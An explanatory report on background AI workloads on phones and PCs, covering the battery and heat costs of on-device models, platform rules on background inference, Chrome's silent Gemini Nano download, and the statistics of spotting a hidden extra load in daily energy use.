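Personal AI agents could make round-the-clock activity normal for a home computer, because people can leave them working all night. *My Mac kept falling asleep on the job, so I built AwakeMate* (2026) describes a developer's overnight runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Mac kept going to sleep partway through, so the developer built a utility that keeps it awake until the agent finishes.

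The developer sells that utility and has an interest in making the problem sound common. One person's account can't show how many people leave agents running, and the number matters because a habit confined to programmers would hardly change the baseline for home computers in general. The account does show that anyone who wants to keep a Mac running continuously has to override its ordinary sleep settings.

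Claude Code normally uses a model on Anthropic's servers. The Mac sends text to the server, receives instructions, then edits files, compiles programs and runs tests. The NPU may sit idle all night while the CPU and network connection are busy at irregular intervals. An agent with a local model would also use the GPU or NPU whenever it processed or generated text, and its energy use would soon matter on a laptop.

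An agent that uses a cloud model may still make unauthorized use harder to recognize than photo analysis does. Photo analysis is a known job that runs under fairly predictable conditions. A coding agent starts whatever programs its task requires, at any hour, and exchanges data with an outside server throughout. An intruder controlling the computer remotely could produce much the same pattern. The owner could tell very little from the level of activity alone and would have to compare what the agent was asked to do with what the computer did.

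Agents on phones may stay closer to the existing pattern. Xin and colleagues give form filling, calendar management and tasks that span several apps as examples, and they class the steps of such tasks as sporadic bursts. A phone agent finishes filling in a form within minutes, whereas a programmer can give a coding agent enough work to last until morning.

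## Can a phone or PC run AI models all day?

A phone running a language model continuously on battery power would go flat in about 1.5 to 12 hours, depending on the phone and the software. Its case could become uncomfortably warm within two minutes. Phones can still run language models in short bursts and very small neural networks around the clock. A plugged-in PC can run a language model all day for a few cents' worth of electricity.

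### What it costs the battery

*The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) gives the capacity of a Pixel 8 battery as 4.575 amp-hours at 3.89 volts, which is 17.8 watt-hours. A model that drew a steady 4 watts would drain the battery in 17.8 ÷ 4 = 4.45 hours, even if the phone did nothing else. If the model ran only 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day, it would use 4 × 24 × 0.05 = 4.8 watt-hours a day, about 27% of a full charge.

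The 4-watt figure is an assumption, and some measured figures are higher and others lower. *T-MAN* (2025), which presents software for running language models on Qualcomm's NPU, reports that a whole OnePlus 12 phone draws 4.7–5.0 watts when the NPU does the work and 8.2 watts when the CPU does. At 8.2 watts, the same 72 minutes would use 55% of the Pixel's charge.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *MNN-AECS*, found that three phones drew 8–10 watts while running a model with 1.5 billion weights on the CPU. Twenty conversations used 6% of the battery on a Xiaomi 15 Pro and 25% on an iPhone 12, which is older and has less than half the battery capacity. They report that the conversations took under 15 minutes, but dividing their energy figures by their power figures gives about 10 minutes for the Xiaomi and 22 for the iPhone. If the iPhone used 25% of its battery every 22 minutes, a full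 charge would last about an hour and a half.

Everyday AI features need much less than a 5% duty cycle. A hundred notification summaries a day would keep a phone's NPU busy for only a few minutes. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion weights on a OnePlus 15 and measured about 0.007 joules per prompt token and 0.4 joules per answer token. Summarizing a 500-token message in 30 tokens would therefore use about 16 joules. A hundred such summaries would use 0.43 watt-hours (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules), or 2.4% of the Pixel's battery.

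The same number of summaries can use far more energy in other setups. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026), a Galaxy S25 Ultra wrote summaries of up to 100 tokens on its CPU. Each took about 50 joules with a model of half a billion weights and more than 300 joules with one of 9 billion. A hundred of these summaries a day would use 8% of the Pixel's charge with the small model and 47% with the large one. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights needed about as much energy as an ordinary model with 1 to 2 billion.

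*UbiHearo* (2026) describes an always-on assistant that saves energy by working in bursts. The app runs on a Pixel 8 and notifies deaf and hard-of-hearing people of sounds around them. It samples the microphone for up to 1.6 seconds at a time, or up to 1 second once the battery is down to half. Two models with a combined 3.3 billion weights start up only when a simple statistical detector picks up a significant sound, and verified alarms and sirens trigger an alert without the models. The share of time the models run therefore depends on the owner's surroundings, and could be much higher on a noisy street than in a quiet office.

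Tiny networks use far less energy. *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (2025) describes a heart-monitoring patch whose NPU ran a small network continuously on 0.086 milliwatts, or 7.4 joules a day, not counting the sensor. The Pixel's battery holds enough energy to run that network for more than 20 years.

### Heat

Most phones have no fan and can only shed heat through the case. When a chip gets too hot, the phone throttles it by lowering its clock speed, which reduces heat but also slows the chip down.

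In *EnerInfer*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran language models on the NPU of a high-end phone. At the default settings, which use the highest NPU and memory frequencies, the back of the phone passed 42°C, which they treat as the limit for comfort, within 100 seconds. It passed 45°C within 200 seconds. When the phone was already at 37°C, it reached 42°C in 40 seconds, after generating 690 tokens.

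Running the model more slowly helped a good deal. At more efficient frequencies, the warm phone generated 1,784 tokens over 165 seconds before reaching 42°C. With software that predicted the temperature and slowed the model further as needed, the phone stayed below that limit for more than 350 seconds. That is only about six minutes, so the test doesn't show that the phone could have run the model all night.

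Running a model more slowly also saves energy, because a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency. When Zou and colleagues slowed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16.8 to 5.6 tokens per second, it produced 62% more tokens per joule used by the NPU and memory. People read at about 5 tokens per second, so even someone reading the output might not mind the slower speed. Nobody waits for a background job, so an operating system has good reason to run it slowly. The job then takes longer but is less likely to make a phone noticeably warm.

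Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, tested sustained use by giving a model with 1.5 billion weights the same 258-token prompt 20 times, with a one-second gap between runs. An iPhone 16 Pro started at up to 40 tokens per second, averaged about 25 from the third run onward and finished near 24, a loss of roughly 40%. The test took about 11 minutes and used 5% of the battery. The phone's battery reading is coarse, but at that rate a full charge would last less than four hours.

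A Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed less, from a peak of 12 tokens per second to about 10. The researchers had turned off its display and fed it the prompt in small pieces to keep it cool. In earlier runs without those measures, Android had forced the GPU down to its lowest speed. With them, 20 runs took 50 minutes and used 7% of the battery, which implies about 12 hours on a full charge. The phone drew an average of 1.6 watts.

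Both phones ran the model on the GPU because the software didn't use their NPUs. The results therefore show how well the phones handle sustained heat, but they are weak evidence of how efficient an NPU would be. The tests also used only one phone of each kind and one prompt.

### A power figure that is too low

Tummalapalli and colleagues tested only one NPU, a Hailo-10H add-on module attached to a small single-board computer, the Raspberry Pi 5. The NPU generated 6.9 tokens per second with almost no variation and never throttled. They report that the computer and NPU together drew an average of 1.87 watts, and conclude that such a device could run continuously on a small power supply.

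The paper's hardware list gives the same setup an idle draw of about 3.5 watts. A computer can't use less power while running a model than while idle, so 1.87 watts can't be the total. The sensor was on the Raspberry Pi's internal supply lines, and the NPU's supply had no sensor, which might explain the missing power.

If the total was at least 3.5 watts, each token used at least 0.51 joules instead of the reported 0.27. The steady speed is still good evidence that a small NPU can avoid throttling, but the power figure isn't a reliable basis for estimating how little energy an always-on model needs.

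### Why an efficient processor can use more energy

Energy is power multiplied by time. An NPU can use little energy for each multiplication and still use more than another processor over a whole task if it takes longer, or if other parts of the chip have to stay powered on while it works.

Cai and colleagues measured energy use with the counters built into Qualcomm's chips. They kept the phones cool, in airplane mode and with the screen off, so throttling did not affect the results. On a OnePlus 15, a model with 1.5 billion weights used 0.32 joules per answer token on the NPU with Qualcomm's software, and 0.097 joules on the CPU with llama.cpp. A 100-token answer would take 4.3 seconds and 32 joules on the NPU, and 1.8 seconds and 9.7 joules on the CPU.

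Reading the prompt, by contrast, took less energy on the NPU, at 0.0056 joules per token compared with 0.015 on the CPU. At these rates, the NPU uses less energy overall only when the prompt is more than about 24 times as long as the answer. The NPU therefore suits search indexing, where a model reads whole documents and writes no text, much better than it suits a chatbot.

Several things make writing expensive on the NPU:

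- **Memory.** The NPU read from main memory, the bottleneck in decode, at about 40 GB per second, against 57–60 for the CPU.
- **Handing over work.** Each token takes about 533 separate operations, and the CPU has to send each of them to the NPU. A round trip takes 20–30 microseconds, although many of the operations need only 1–3 microseconds of useful work. The delays add about 13 milliseconds to every token.
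- **Waiting.** The CPU can use up to 30% of the energy just by checking on the NPU and coordinating its work. The NPU also stays powered after finishing an operation until the CPU notices.
- **Empty space.** NPU software usually prepares for a long conversation in advance. Preparing for 4,096 tokens instead of 16 made writing 20–24% slower, even when the actual text was short.

Much of this waste comes from settings. Making the CPU check on the NPU more often cut total energy use by 31–38% because the NPU could stop sooner. Cai and colleagues estimate that combining this with a lower CPU speed and a change to how the NPU goes to sleep would reduce energy use by about 53%.

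Different software on the same phone cut the NPU's energy use to 0.087 joules per answer token, slightly less than the CPU's. It did this by storing the model's intermediate results as 16-bit integers, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting text.

The power draws below come from phones running small language models. The figures for Cai and colleagues are the energy used per answer token multiplied by the number of tokens generated per second.

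| Source | Phone | Weights | Processor | Average power | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Xiaomi 15 Pro | 1.5 billion | CPU | 9.9 W | Whole phone |
| *T-MAN* | OnePlus 12 | 2 billion | CPU | 8.2 W | Whole phone |
| *T-MAN* | OnePlus 12 | 2 billion | NPU | 4.9 W | Whole phone |
| Cai and colleagues | OnePlus 15 | 1.5 billion | CPU | 5.4 W | Main chip |
| Cai and colleagues | OnePlus 15 | 1.5 billion | NPU, Qualcomm's software | 7.4 W | Main chip |
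| Cai and colleagues | OnePlus 15 | 1.5 billion | NPU, 16-bit intermediate results | 3.0 W | Main chip |
| Tummalapalli and colleagues | Galaxy S24 Ultra | 1.5 billion | GPU | 1.6 W | Whole phone, display off |

*When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* reports that moving all the layers of a model with 3 billion weights from the CPU to the NPU increased a phone's battery drain by 22% with a prompt of about 320 tokens, 32% with 640 and 51% with 1,280. The phone had Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip and ran the model in llama.cpp. The increase grew with prompt length because the NPU was slower than the CPU at reading prompts in this software. The NPU version also lacked one important operation, so the phone kept passing that work back to the CPU.

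Cai and colleagues found that llama.cpp left the fastest part of the NPU unused, so the 51% doesn't apply to NPUs in general. *T-MAN* used the same generation of chip with software written to keep all the work on the NPU, and it needed about a fifth of the CPU's energy per answer token.

PCs show a similar pattern. *TileFuse* (2026) measured two AMD laptop chips with a laboratory power supply while a model with 8 billion weights read a 4,096-token prompt. Moving most of that work from the GPU to the NPU cut total energy by 65% on one chip and 53% on the other. In *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026), a simple way of splitting a model between the CPU and NPU of a desktop Mac chip used about twice as much energy as the CPU alone, and a more careful split used about half as much as the CPU alone.

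A company that writes its own operating system and NPU software can probably get most of these savings. An outside program that comes with a general-purpose tool such as llama.cpp may not, so it could warm the device more than a built-in feature doing the same work.

### A PC on mains power

A plugged-in PC doesn't depend on its battery, and most PCs have fans. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' test, a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 GPU generated 132 tokens per second while the GPU drew 34 watts. The GPU warmed from 55°C to 70°C but didn't throttle. The test lasted only about six minutes, though a GPU designed for hours of gaming should be able to run much longer.

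The researchers ran the same laptop on battery, and it lost 12% of its charge in those six minutes. At that rate a full battery would last less than an hour, so the laptop would need to be plugged in to run all day. The researchers estimate two to three hours of battery life, perhaps because they leave out the power used by the rest of the laptop.

Running a model all day on mains power costs little. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) estimates that a Mac mini with an M2 Pro chip draws about 40 watts while running a model with 11 billion weights. The estimate is based on published power ratings, not direct measurement. Running all day at that power would use 0.96 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 19 cents at an illustrative price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

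An NPU could use far less. On the laptop that Zou and colleagues tested, the NPU and memory together drew 2.6–3.8 watts at one medium speed setting, depending on the model. Running all day at that power would use less than 0.1 kilowatt-hours, costing under 2 cents. Neither the electricity bill nor the battery would prevent a plugged-in laptop from running a model around the clock, and the fan might never get loud at such low power.

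A phone on a charger falls between the two. It no longer runs out of energy, but it still can't get rid of much heat, and charging adds more. It can do more overnight than it could in a pocket, as long as it works slowly.

### Phones and servers

A phone fetches the model's weights again for every token, and it serves only one person. A server can use each fetch to produce the next token for many people at once. This is called batching, and it divides the energy each fetch uses among all of them.

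Guégain and Coignion compared a Pixel 8 and an iPhone 14 to a server with an Nvidia A100 GPU. They tested 18 versions of small language models with 1 billion to 4 billion weights. On average, the phones used three times as much energy per token as the server did when it handled 100 prompts at once. When the server handled one prompt at a time, it used 5.4 times as much energy per token as it did with 100, which made it less efficient than the phones.

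Moving a model from the phone to the batched server saved an average of 65% of the energy for the Pixel and 48% for the iPhone. The Pixel therefore used nearly three times as much energy as the server, and the iPhone about twice as much.

These figures leave out some energy use on both sides. By the paper's factors, cooling, networking and other data center equipment multiply the server's energy use by about 1.8, and charger losses multiply the phone's by 1.25. Including both lowers the average ratio from 3 to about 2.1.

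Better phone software could narrow the gap further, since the test app used llama.cpp. Guégain and Coignion also ran the same small model on the phone and the server, whereas a cloud service may answer with a much larger one. In that case, a phone that handles a simple request with a small model could use less energy than the server.

The server's estimated advantage is larger for emissions. Phones caused five to seven times the emissions per token of the batched server, and well over four-fifths of the phones' emissions came from manufacturing them. This result depends on the assumption that people replace the whole phone when its battery wears out.

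### Where vendors are likely to put the work

A twofold or threefold difference in energy use probably won't determine whether a company runs AI models on phones or on its own servers, because the company pays for the servers, while phone owners pay for their phones' electricity and battery wear. The company can therefore save money by moving work onto phones even if total energy use goes up.

At the 5% duty cycle from the battery example, the electricity would cost the owner less than 50 cents a year. Battery wear matters more, because using 27% of a charge every day adds up to almost 100 full charge cycles a year. Phone batteries typically last 500 to 1,000 cycles before their capacity falls to 80%, so this load alone would use up between a tenth and a fifth of that life each year. The owner would notice having to charge the phone earlier in the day long before the battery reached that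 point.

The effect on the battery also depends on how much data the phone would otherwise have to send. Streaming the heart patch's raw signal by radio took 13 to 31 times as much power as analyzing it on the patch, so local processing clearly uses less power for continuous sensing. A written request is much smaller and takes little power to send. In Zou and colleagues' test of an app that polishes text, running the model on the phone took about 1.4 times as much power as sending the text to the cloud.

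Vendors therefore have good reason to keep sensing and short private tasks on the phone and to leave long answers from large models in the cloud. Apple already divides the work roughly this way, according to Huang and colleagues, with a model of 3 billion weights handling simple tasks on the device. Vendors may run more on the phone than battery life alone would justify, for the sake of privacy and offline use. Long jobs that must run locally can wait until the phone is charging, as Apple's photo analysis does.

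Guégain and Coignion suggest that apps should use a more capable model when the phone is plugged in and a smaller one as the battery runs down. If developers do that, the same task will produce different loads depending on the phone's power state, so an administrator would need to know whether a device was plugged in before judging whether its activity was normal.

Constant background AI is most feasible on PCs that stay plugged in, where the energy costs pennies and a fan removes the heat. On an unplugged phone, a model that ran for hours would still drain the battery quickly enough for the owner to notice, whether or not they had authorized it.

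## Who decides what may run in the background?

On phones, Apple and Google mostly decide what may run in the background. Their own features can run a model when nobody is using the phone, while other companies' apps get little or no background time with the phone's built-in model. On PCs, the decision is mostly up to whoever installs the software. A Windows or Mac program can include its own model and run it at any time, and Google's Chrome browser has put a language model on computers whose owners never asked for one.

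### Android's shared model

Android keeps one copy of Gemini Nano, Google's small language model, in a system service named AICore, which can refuse requests from apps. Google's developer documentation, *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, permits inference only while an app is the top one on the screen. Any other request returns the error BACKGROUND_USE_BLOCKED. Apps that must keep working off screen, such as music players, normally run what Android calls a foreground service, but Google blocks AI requests from those too.

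Apps on the screen also have quotas. An app that makes too many requests in a short time gets a "busy" error and can try again after a pause. An app that uses up a longer-term quota, such as a daily one, gets a different error. Google gives no figure for either quota.

*Gemini Nano on Android*, a developer conference talk by two Google employees (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026), describes looser rules than the documentation does. In their account, background requests wait in a queue behind those from the app in use, and some developers process large batches overnight while the phone charges. The stricter documentation still applies to outside developers. According to a note in the published version of the talk, the two accounts conflict, and overnight processing won't work with the current interface. Gaymond may have had Google's own features in mind, or apps that bring their own models.

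Google was already refusing background requests in September 2025, citing "the current lack of background usage quota". Under that wording, Google could still grant a quota later, so an administrator who relies on the ban should check that it still applies after each major update.

Google's *About Android AICore* describes a service that "runs in the background" and supports Google's own features, such as scam detection and suggested replies. The phone's owner has no setting to give another app the same background access through AICore, even to let a notes app summarize a year of notes overnight.

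Beebom Gadgets' *Unlocking Your Phone's Bootloader Will Disable Many Gemini AI Features, Confirms Google* reports that owners lose access to the Gemini Nano model if they unlock the bootloader, the startup software that normally prevents a phone from loading a modified operating system.

### iPhones under iOS 27

Apple lets other companies' apps use its built-in model in the background, but iOS limits how often. Apple hasn't given developers a number for the limit, and its staff have explained it in several ways.

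In *Rate limit exceeded when using Foundation Model framework* (2025), Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations team relayed a colleague's statement that the limit applied only when the device was on battery and the app was in the background. But in *Overly strict foundation model rate limit when used in app extension* (2025), the developer of a Safari extension reported reaching the limit after four requests sent 30 seconds apart. A later post in the thread added that this also happened on mains power, and that the model then stayed unavailable for minutes. Gubarenko's *iOS 26* reports a different answer from an Apple question session, that iOS pauses or unloads the model when an app goes into the background.

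Apple's engineers were clearer about iOS 27 in sessions held in June 2026, while it was in testing. In Apple's *Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), they confirmed that the model can run in the background and from widgets, though iOS may reject a request if the phone is busy, such as with a game. In a second session, Apple (2026) said that iOS limits apps only when they are in the background and the system is under heavy load. When a developer asked how much time an app gets each time iOS wakes it in the background, the engineers gave no figure. In the forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, an Apple engineer advised developers to assume that iOS might throttle or cancel excessive background requests.

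The background limit therefore still applies in iOS 27. The exemption for plugged-in phones doesn't appear in any of these newer explanations, and the Safari developer's report was already evidence against it in 2025.

iOS may treat an app's work as background activity even while the owner is using the app. Enderlyn (2026), in *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC*, described a camera app that analyzed each photo as the user took it. After 12 to 18 photos, iOS refused further analysis requests until the user restarted the app. The analysis ran on Apple's servers, but the refusal seemed to come from a safety check on the phone. An Apple employee guessed that iOS was counting the work as background activity, although the app was open on the screen. Moving the analysis to a separate pop-up screen fixed the problem, but the developer didn't know why.

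Android's rule is much more useful to an administrator than Apple's. Android doesn't let third-party apps run inference through the shared model in the background, so any such activity is suspicious. iPhones allow some, but the limit is unpublished and changes with whatever else the phone is doing.

### Apps that bring their own model

These rules cover only the shared models. A developer can put a different model inside an app and run it directly on the phone's processors, and then only the operating system's general limits on background work apply. Anyone who wanted to use a stranger's phone for their own computing would probably do this, because the shared service runs only the platform owner's model.

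Android generally requires an app that works continuously in the background to run a foreground service, which displays a notification. An app can instead use a scheduled job, which Android can delay to save power. Either way, the app can still use a model. For developers who want to use their own model, Muntenescu and Gaymond recommend Google's LiteRT-LM software and leave them to measure the effect on the battery. Gaymond put the smallest useful language models at roughly 1 GB, so a simple flashlight app that contained one would look unusually large in the phone's list of storage use.

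On iPhones, an app must request background time through Apple's Background Tasks framework. An Apple talk transcribed by WWDC Index describes the time iOS grants as "opportunistic, often discretionary, and tightly managed", and adds that the work counts toward the app's total in Battery settings. An Apple engineer in *Deployments and Entitemments ability* warned developers to keep background models small enough for the phone's memory, and said that a model running on the GPU may need a special permission from Apple. That permission may be of little use on a phone, since a developer in *BGContinuedProcessingTask GPU access* reported that no iPhone supported background GPU work under iOS 26.

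Apple's policy on background use of the Neural Engine, its NPU, is less clear. The developer post *Is Core AI capable of submitting Neural Engine requests in the background?* reports that apps could use it reliably in the background under iOS 26 but not in the first test version of iOS 27. The change might have been a bug or a new policy. If it was a policy, background apps on an iPhone could use only the CPU, where even a small language model drains the battery quickly.

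### Macs and Windows PCs

Macs are much more permissive. In the Apple session on machine learning, an engineer said the background limit "does not apply at all" on macOS, although the system still prioritizes whatever the user is doing. Engineers at Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026) were more cautious, promising only that foreground apps would be fine.

Apple may have relaxed its rules in the year before Enderlyn's test. In *Model Rate Limits?* (2025), a developer's command-line tool on a Mac hit a limit after about ten requests and still couldn't use the model half an hour later. Enderlyn's camera app never reached the limit on a test version of macOS 27. Macs probably now have no background limit, or only a loose one.

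macOS 27 also includes a command, "fm serve", that makes Apple's model available to other programs on the same computer. *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?* quotes the legal notice that comes with it, which forbids using the models from other programs "except as expressly permitted". An honest developer has to ask Apple what that means, as this one did. An intruder can ignore it.

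Windows checks which app is asking to use its built-in AI models. According to Microsoft, an app must have a package identity, which is a name Windows can verify, and must declare in advance that it uses them. For Phi Silica, the language model in Windows, Microsoft also requires special authorization or a token. None of these checks depends on whether the app is on the screen, so an app that has passed them could presumably keep sending requests in the background.

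Microsoft describes the AI features and developer tools on Copilot+ PCs as running "locally and in the background at all times". This more likely means that the models are always available than that they are always running, since the same description covers a tool for enlarging images, which has nothing to process until someone gives it an image.

A program that comes with its own model avoids even these checks on a PC. Anyone can download llama.cpp and a model and leave them running on the CPU or GPU without permission from Microsoft or Apple. The main limit is that the computer may go to sleep, but a program can usually prevent that. A company's administrator can restrict which programs employees install, but on most home PCs the only administrator is the owner.

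### What an unknown app could pass for

An intruder's program is hardest to recognize when legitimate programs of the same kind behave the same way. Phones have few such programs, because most permitted background inference comes from the platform owner's features, such as photo analysis and message screening, and runs in the platform owner's processes. A wallpaper app that keeps the NPU busy at 3 a.m. looks unlike any of these features, even on a phone that is busy overall.

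That argument holds only if it's possible to tell which app is responsible and the intruder hasn't taken over the operating system or disguised the program as a system process. It also doesn't cover an app that does unauthorized work while the owner has it open. A game that secretly ran other computations would do so in the foreground, where iOS sets no limit on the shared model and players expect the phone to get warm.

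The argument is weaker on PCs. Photo editors, coding agents and browsers can all run models in the background for legitimate reasons, and any program the owner installs may do the same. An unfamiliar program using the GPU overnight could be an intruder's or a tool the owner installed last week and forgot about.

### The Chrome download

A legitimate program can install an AI model on a computer without the owner's knowledge. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, on his blog That Privacy Guy, that Chrome had downloaded Gemini Nano to his Mac without asking. He noticed the download during a routine check of disk use. Its main file, weights.bin, took up about 4 GB.

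Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on April 23 for an automated privacy audit. Software opened websites one after another and stayed on each for five minutes, and no person touched the keyboard or mouse. According to the Mac's log of file changes, Chrome created a folder for the model on the afternoon of April 24 and moved the finished file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Hanff also cited reports from Windows users that Chrome downloaded the file again after they deleted it.

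Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed the main points. Its reporter found the file on one Mac and deleted the folder, but the file returned several minutes later. Two other computers didn't have the file at first, but it appeared on one of them shortly after a Chrome update.

Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model powers scam detection and tools for web developers. It said Chrome removes the model automatically when a device runs low on resources. It also said it had begun rolling out a switch in Chrome's settings in February 2026 that removes the model and stops further downloads.

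Engadget pointed out that Hanff had missed that switch when he wrote that home users could stop the downloads only by changing Chrome's experimental settings, using tools meant for businesses, or uninstalling the browser. But he was partly right, because on May 8 Android Authority (2026) reported that the switch still hadn't reached all users.

The trigger for the download is less certain than Hanff suggests. He attributes it to a feature setting that Google was rolling out to Chrome users, but Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes another possible trigger. The download normally starts when a website first tries to use one of Chrome's AI functions. In a newly started profile with scam detection active, it can start when a site merely checks whether the functions are available. Hanff's audit was loading site after site in a new profile, so one of those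 sites may have triggered the download. The website would then be partly responsible, but the computer's owner still wouldn't have asked for the model.

Google has since disclosed that Chrome downloads the model only to computers with about 20 GB of free space and an unmetered internet connection, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026). The connection requirement partly answers Hanff's complaint that the download could consume a month's mobile data, if the computer correctly identifies the connection as metered. Google also warns on its help page that deleting the files by hand does not turn off the features or prevent another download.

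### Storing a model is not running it

A model stored on a disk does no computing. Downloading weights.bin caused a burst of network traffic and disk activity, but the file then added nothing to the computer's baseline activity until a program used it.

Chrome did a little work of its own around the download. According to Google's documentation, it first runs a short graphics test to choose a suitable version of the model. Hanff found a record of one attempt to validate the model, which he takes as proof that Chrome ran it. Even if he is right, that would be a single trial run, which is far less work than constant background inference.

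The model may sit idle for long periods after that. Hanff points out that Chrome's most prominent AI feature, the "AI Mode" button in the address bar, sends questions to Google's servers rather than using the local model. Features that do use it, such as help with writing, run only when the user chooses them. Scam detection could run without a request, but neither Google's statement nor Hanff's report gives a figure for how often it does.

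Storage use is also a poor guide to how much inference a phone is running. After an update, AICore can keep both the old and new versions of its model for up to three days in case the new one fails. An owner would see several extra gigabytes in use, even though the phone was running no extra inference.

A stored model changes who can start the computing. Once Chrome has installed its model on a PC, any website with a secure connection can run it, even on the owner's first visit, with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit, according to TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*. Google's policy for the same family of models is nearly the opposite on Android, where even an app that the owner chose to install can't use Gemini Nano from the background and has a daily quota.

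### What counts as permission

A cryptocurrency miner installed by malware is plainly unauthorized. Chrome's model is a harder case because the owner agreed to install Chrome, but the model came with AI features that were on by default.

Hanff argues that this isn't consent. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Chrome works without the model, so he thinks the exception can't apply. Parisa Tabriz, who heads Chrome, responded that users could opt out. That Privacy Guy answered that opting out "was never the legal standard". Google's best defense is probably that scam detection protects users, but a feature the user never requested doesn't fit the exception well. Hanff's argument is a legal opinion, and a regulator or court could disagree.

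Consent by default also depends on what users read in the settings. Hanff found that Google once promised, in its description of Chrome's switch, that the AI models ran "without sending your data to Google servers", and later removed those words. He suggests that the promise was false, that it was about to become false, or that lawyers thought it too risky. He has no direct evidence for any of these, and an editor might have just shortened the text. Still, someone who left the switch on because of that promise would have agreed to something more specific than the current description offers.

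The legal standard is too strict to be practical for detecting intruders. If every default setting counted as unauthorized, a new PC would be doing unauthorized computing before its owner opened a program, and the label would no longer help anyone find a cryptocurrency miner. But treating everything a trusted vendor does as authorized is too lenient, because it would cover a website that used Chrome's model for work unrelated to the visitor.

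A better test is whether the owner can find out what is running, refuse it, and have the refusal last. Chrome's model failed that test for home users who didn't yet have the switch, because deleting the file, the obvious way to refuse, didn't work. It comes closer to passing now, but owners who never open the settings may not know there is anything to refuse. On company PCs, an administrator can refuse for everyone by disabling the feature through company policy, and Chrome then deletes the model.

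A working off switch also helps with detection, as pausing file indexing does. If an unexplained load continues after the owner turns off Chrome's local model, the model wasn't the cause. If the load stops, the model probably was the cause, but the owner still doesn't know whether Chrome or a website was using it.

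## When does a busier background hide an extra load?

A busier background hides an extra load if the background varies unpredictably or if nobody knows its normal level. This applies to an observer who sees only a total, such as the energy a phone uses each day. An observer who can see individual programs can detect the extra load much more easily.

### Why the average drops out

Suppose a phone's background work uses an average of 2 watt-hours a day. The standard deviation, *s*, measures how much the daily total varies around that average. If the totals follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of days fall within *s* of the average. Now suppose an unauthorized program adds *d* watt-hours every day.

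Random highs and lows partly cancel when the observer averages several days. The average of *n* independent days has a typical random error, called the standard error, of *s*/√*n*. The hidden load raises that average by *d* however long the observer watches, so its size in standard errors is:

*d* ÷ (*s*/√*n*) = *d*√*n*/*s*

A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard errors above normal. On a bell curve, chance alone triggers this alarm in 0.135% of tests. If the hidden load is 0.5 watt-hours a day (a little under 3% of a Pixel 8's battery) and *s* is also 0.5, the load equals three standard errors after nine days.

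This calculation doesn't use the phone's average of 2 watt-hours. If the average doubles to 4, the observer subtracts 4 instead of 2 and still needs nine days. But if *s* rises from 0.5 to 2, the wait grows to 144 days, because four times the variation takes 16 times as long to average out.

Nine days is also optimistic. By then an affected phone's average is expected to sit exactly at the alarm level, so random variation puts half of such phones below it. To catch about 98% of them, the extra load has to equal five standard errors, which takes 25 days, or 400 if *s* is 2. The nine-day figure also assumes that the observer already knows the normal average. If the observer has to estimate it from an equally long clean period, both averages contain random error and the wait doubles, to 18 days of records from before the intrusion and 18 from after it.

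A steady background does little to hide an extra load. *WattsUpDoc*, by Clark, Ransford and colleagues, measured power at the wall outlet for two single-purpose Windows computers, one that mixes intravenous nutrition and one that controls industrial machinery. Both repeat a few tasks, so their power use follows a few patterns. Software trained on examples of normal and abnormal activity classified five-second stretches of power data with at least 94% accuracy when it had seen the malware before, and 84–91% when it had not. The test covered only ordinary malware that made no attempt to disguise its power use.

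Clark, Ransford and Fu observed that cuts in computers' idle power had lowered the "effective noise floor", making activity easier to identify from total power. Background AI could reverse this by making idle devices busy again, but according to the formula, only to the extent that the new work is irregular.

### Same energy, different cover

Two phones can use the same energy for background AI but differ greatly in how well they hide an extra load. One phone writes about 100 notification summaries a day, which would use 0.43 watt-hours at the rates Cai and colleagues measured. If the number of summaries typically varies by 30 from day to day, *s* is about 0.13 watt-hours. A hidden load of 0.5 watt-hours then amounts to almost four standard errors on the first day.

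The other phone runs a 4.3-watt-hour indexing job on one night in ten, at random, and nothing on the others. Its average is also 0.43 watt-hours a day, but its standard deviation is about 1.3. An observer who compares averages would need about 60 days to find the same hidden load.

Averaging is a poor method for the second phone, though. On nine nights out of ten its background work uses almost nothing, so an extra half watt-hour is obvious on any of them. An observer using the median night instead of the mean would find the load within days. To avoid this, the intruder would have to detect the indexing nights and run only then, giving up the other nine nights in ten.

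The owner's use of the phone often matters more than either pattern. *Malware Detection on General-Purpose Computers Using Power Consumption Monitoring* (2017) describes an earlier attempt to detect malware from phones' power consumption, which failed because user activity and signal strength changed the readings unpredictably. Suppose a phone's total daily use has a standard deviation of 3 watt-hours because its owner watches videos on some days and hardly touches it on others. Finding the 0.5-watt-hour load then takes 324 days. Adding the irregular indexing job raises the standard deviation only to about 3.3 watt-hours, because the squares of independent variations add up, and the wait grows to about 384 days.

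Background AI makes an extra load only slightly harder to notice in a phone's daily total, because the owner's habits already make that total vary so much. It matters more to someone who checks the phone only while nobody is using it, because most of the owner's variation is then gone and what remains comes largely from background work.

### Days that resemble each other

The formula treats each day as new evidence. If busy days tend to follow one another, the observer learns less from each additional day, and the random errors cancel more slowly.

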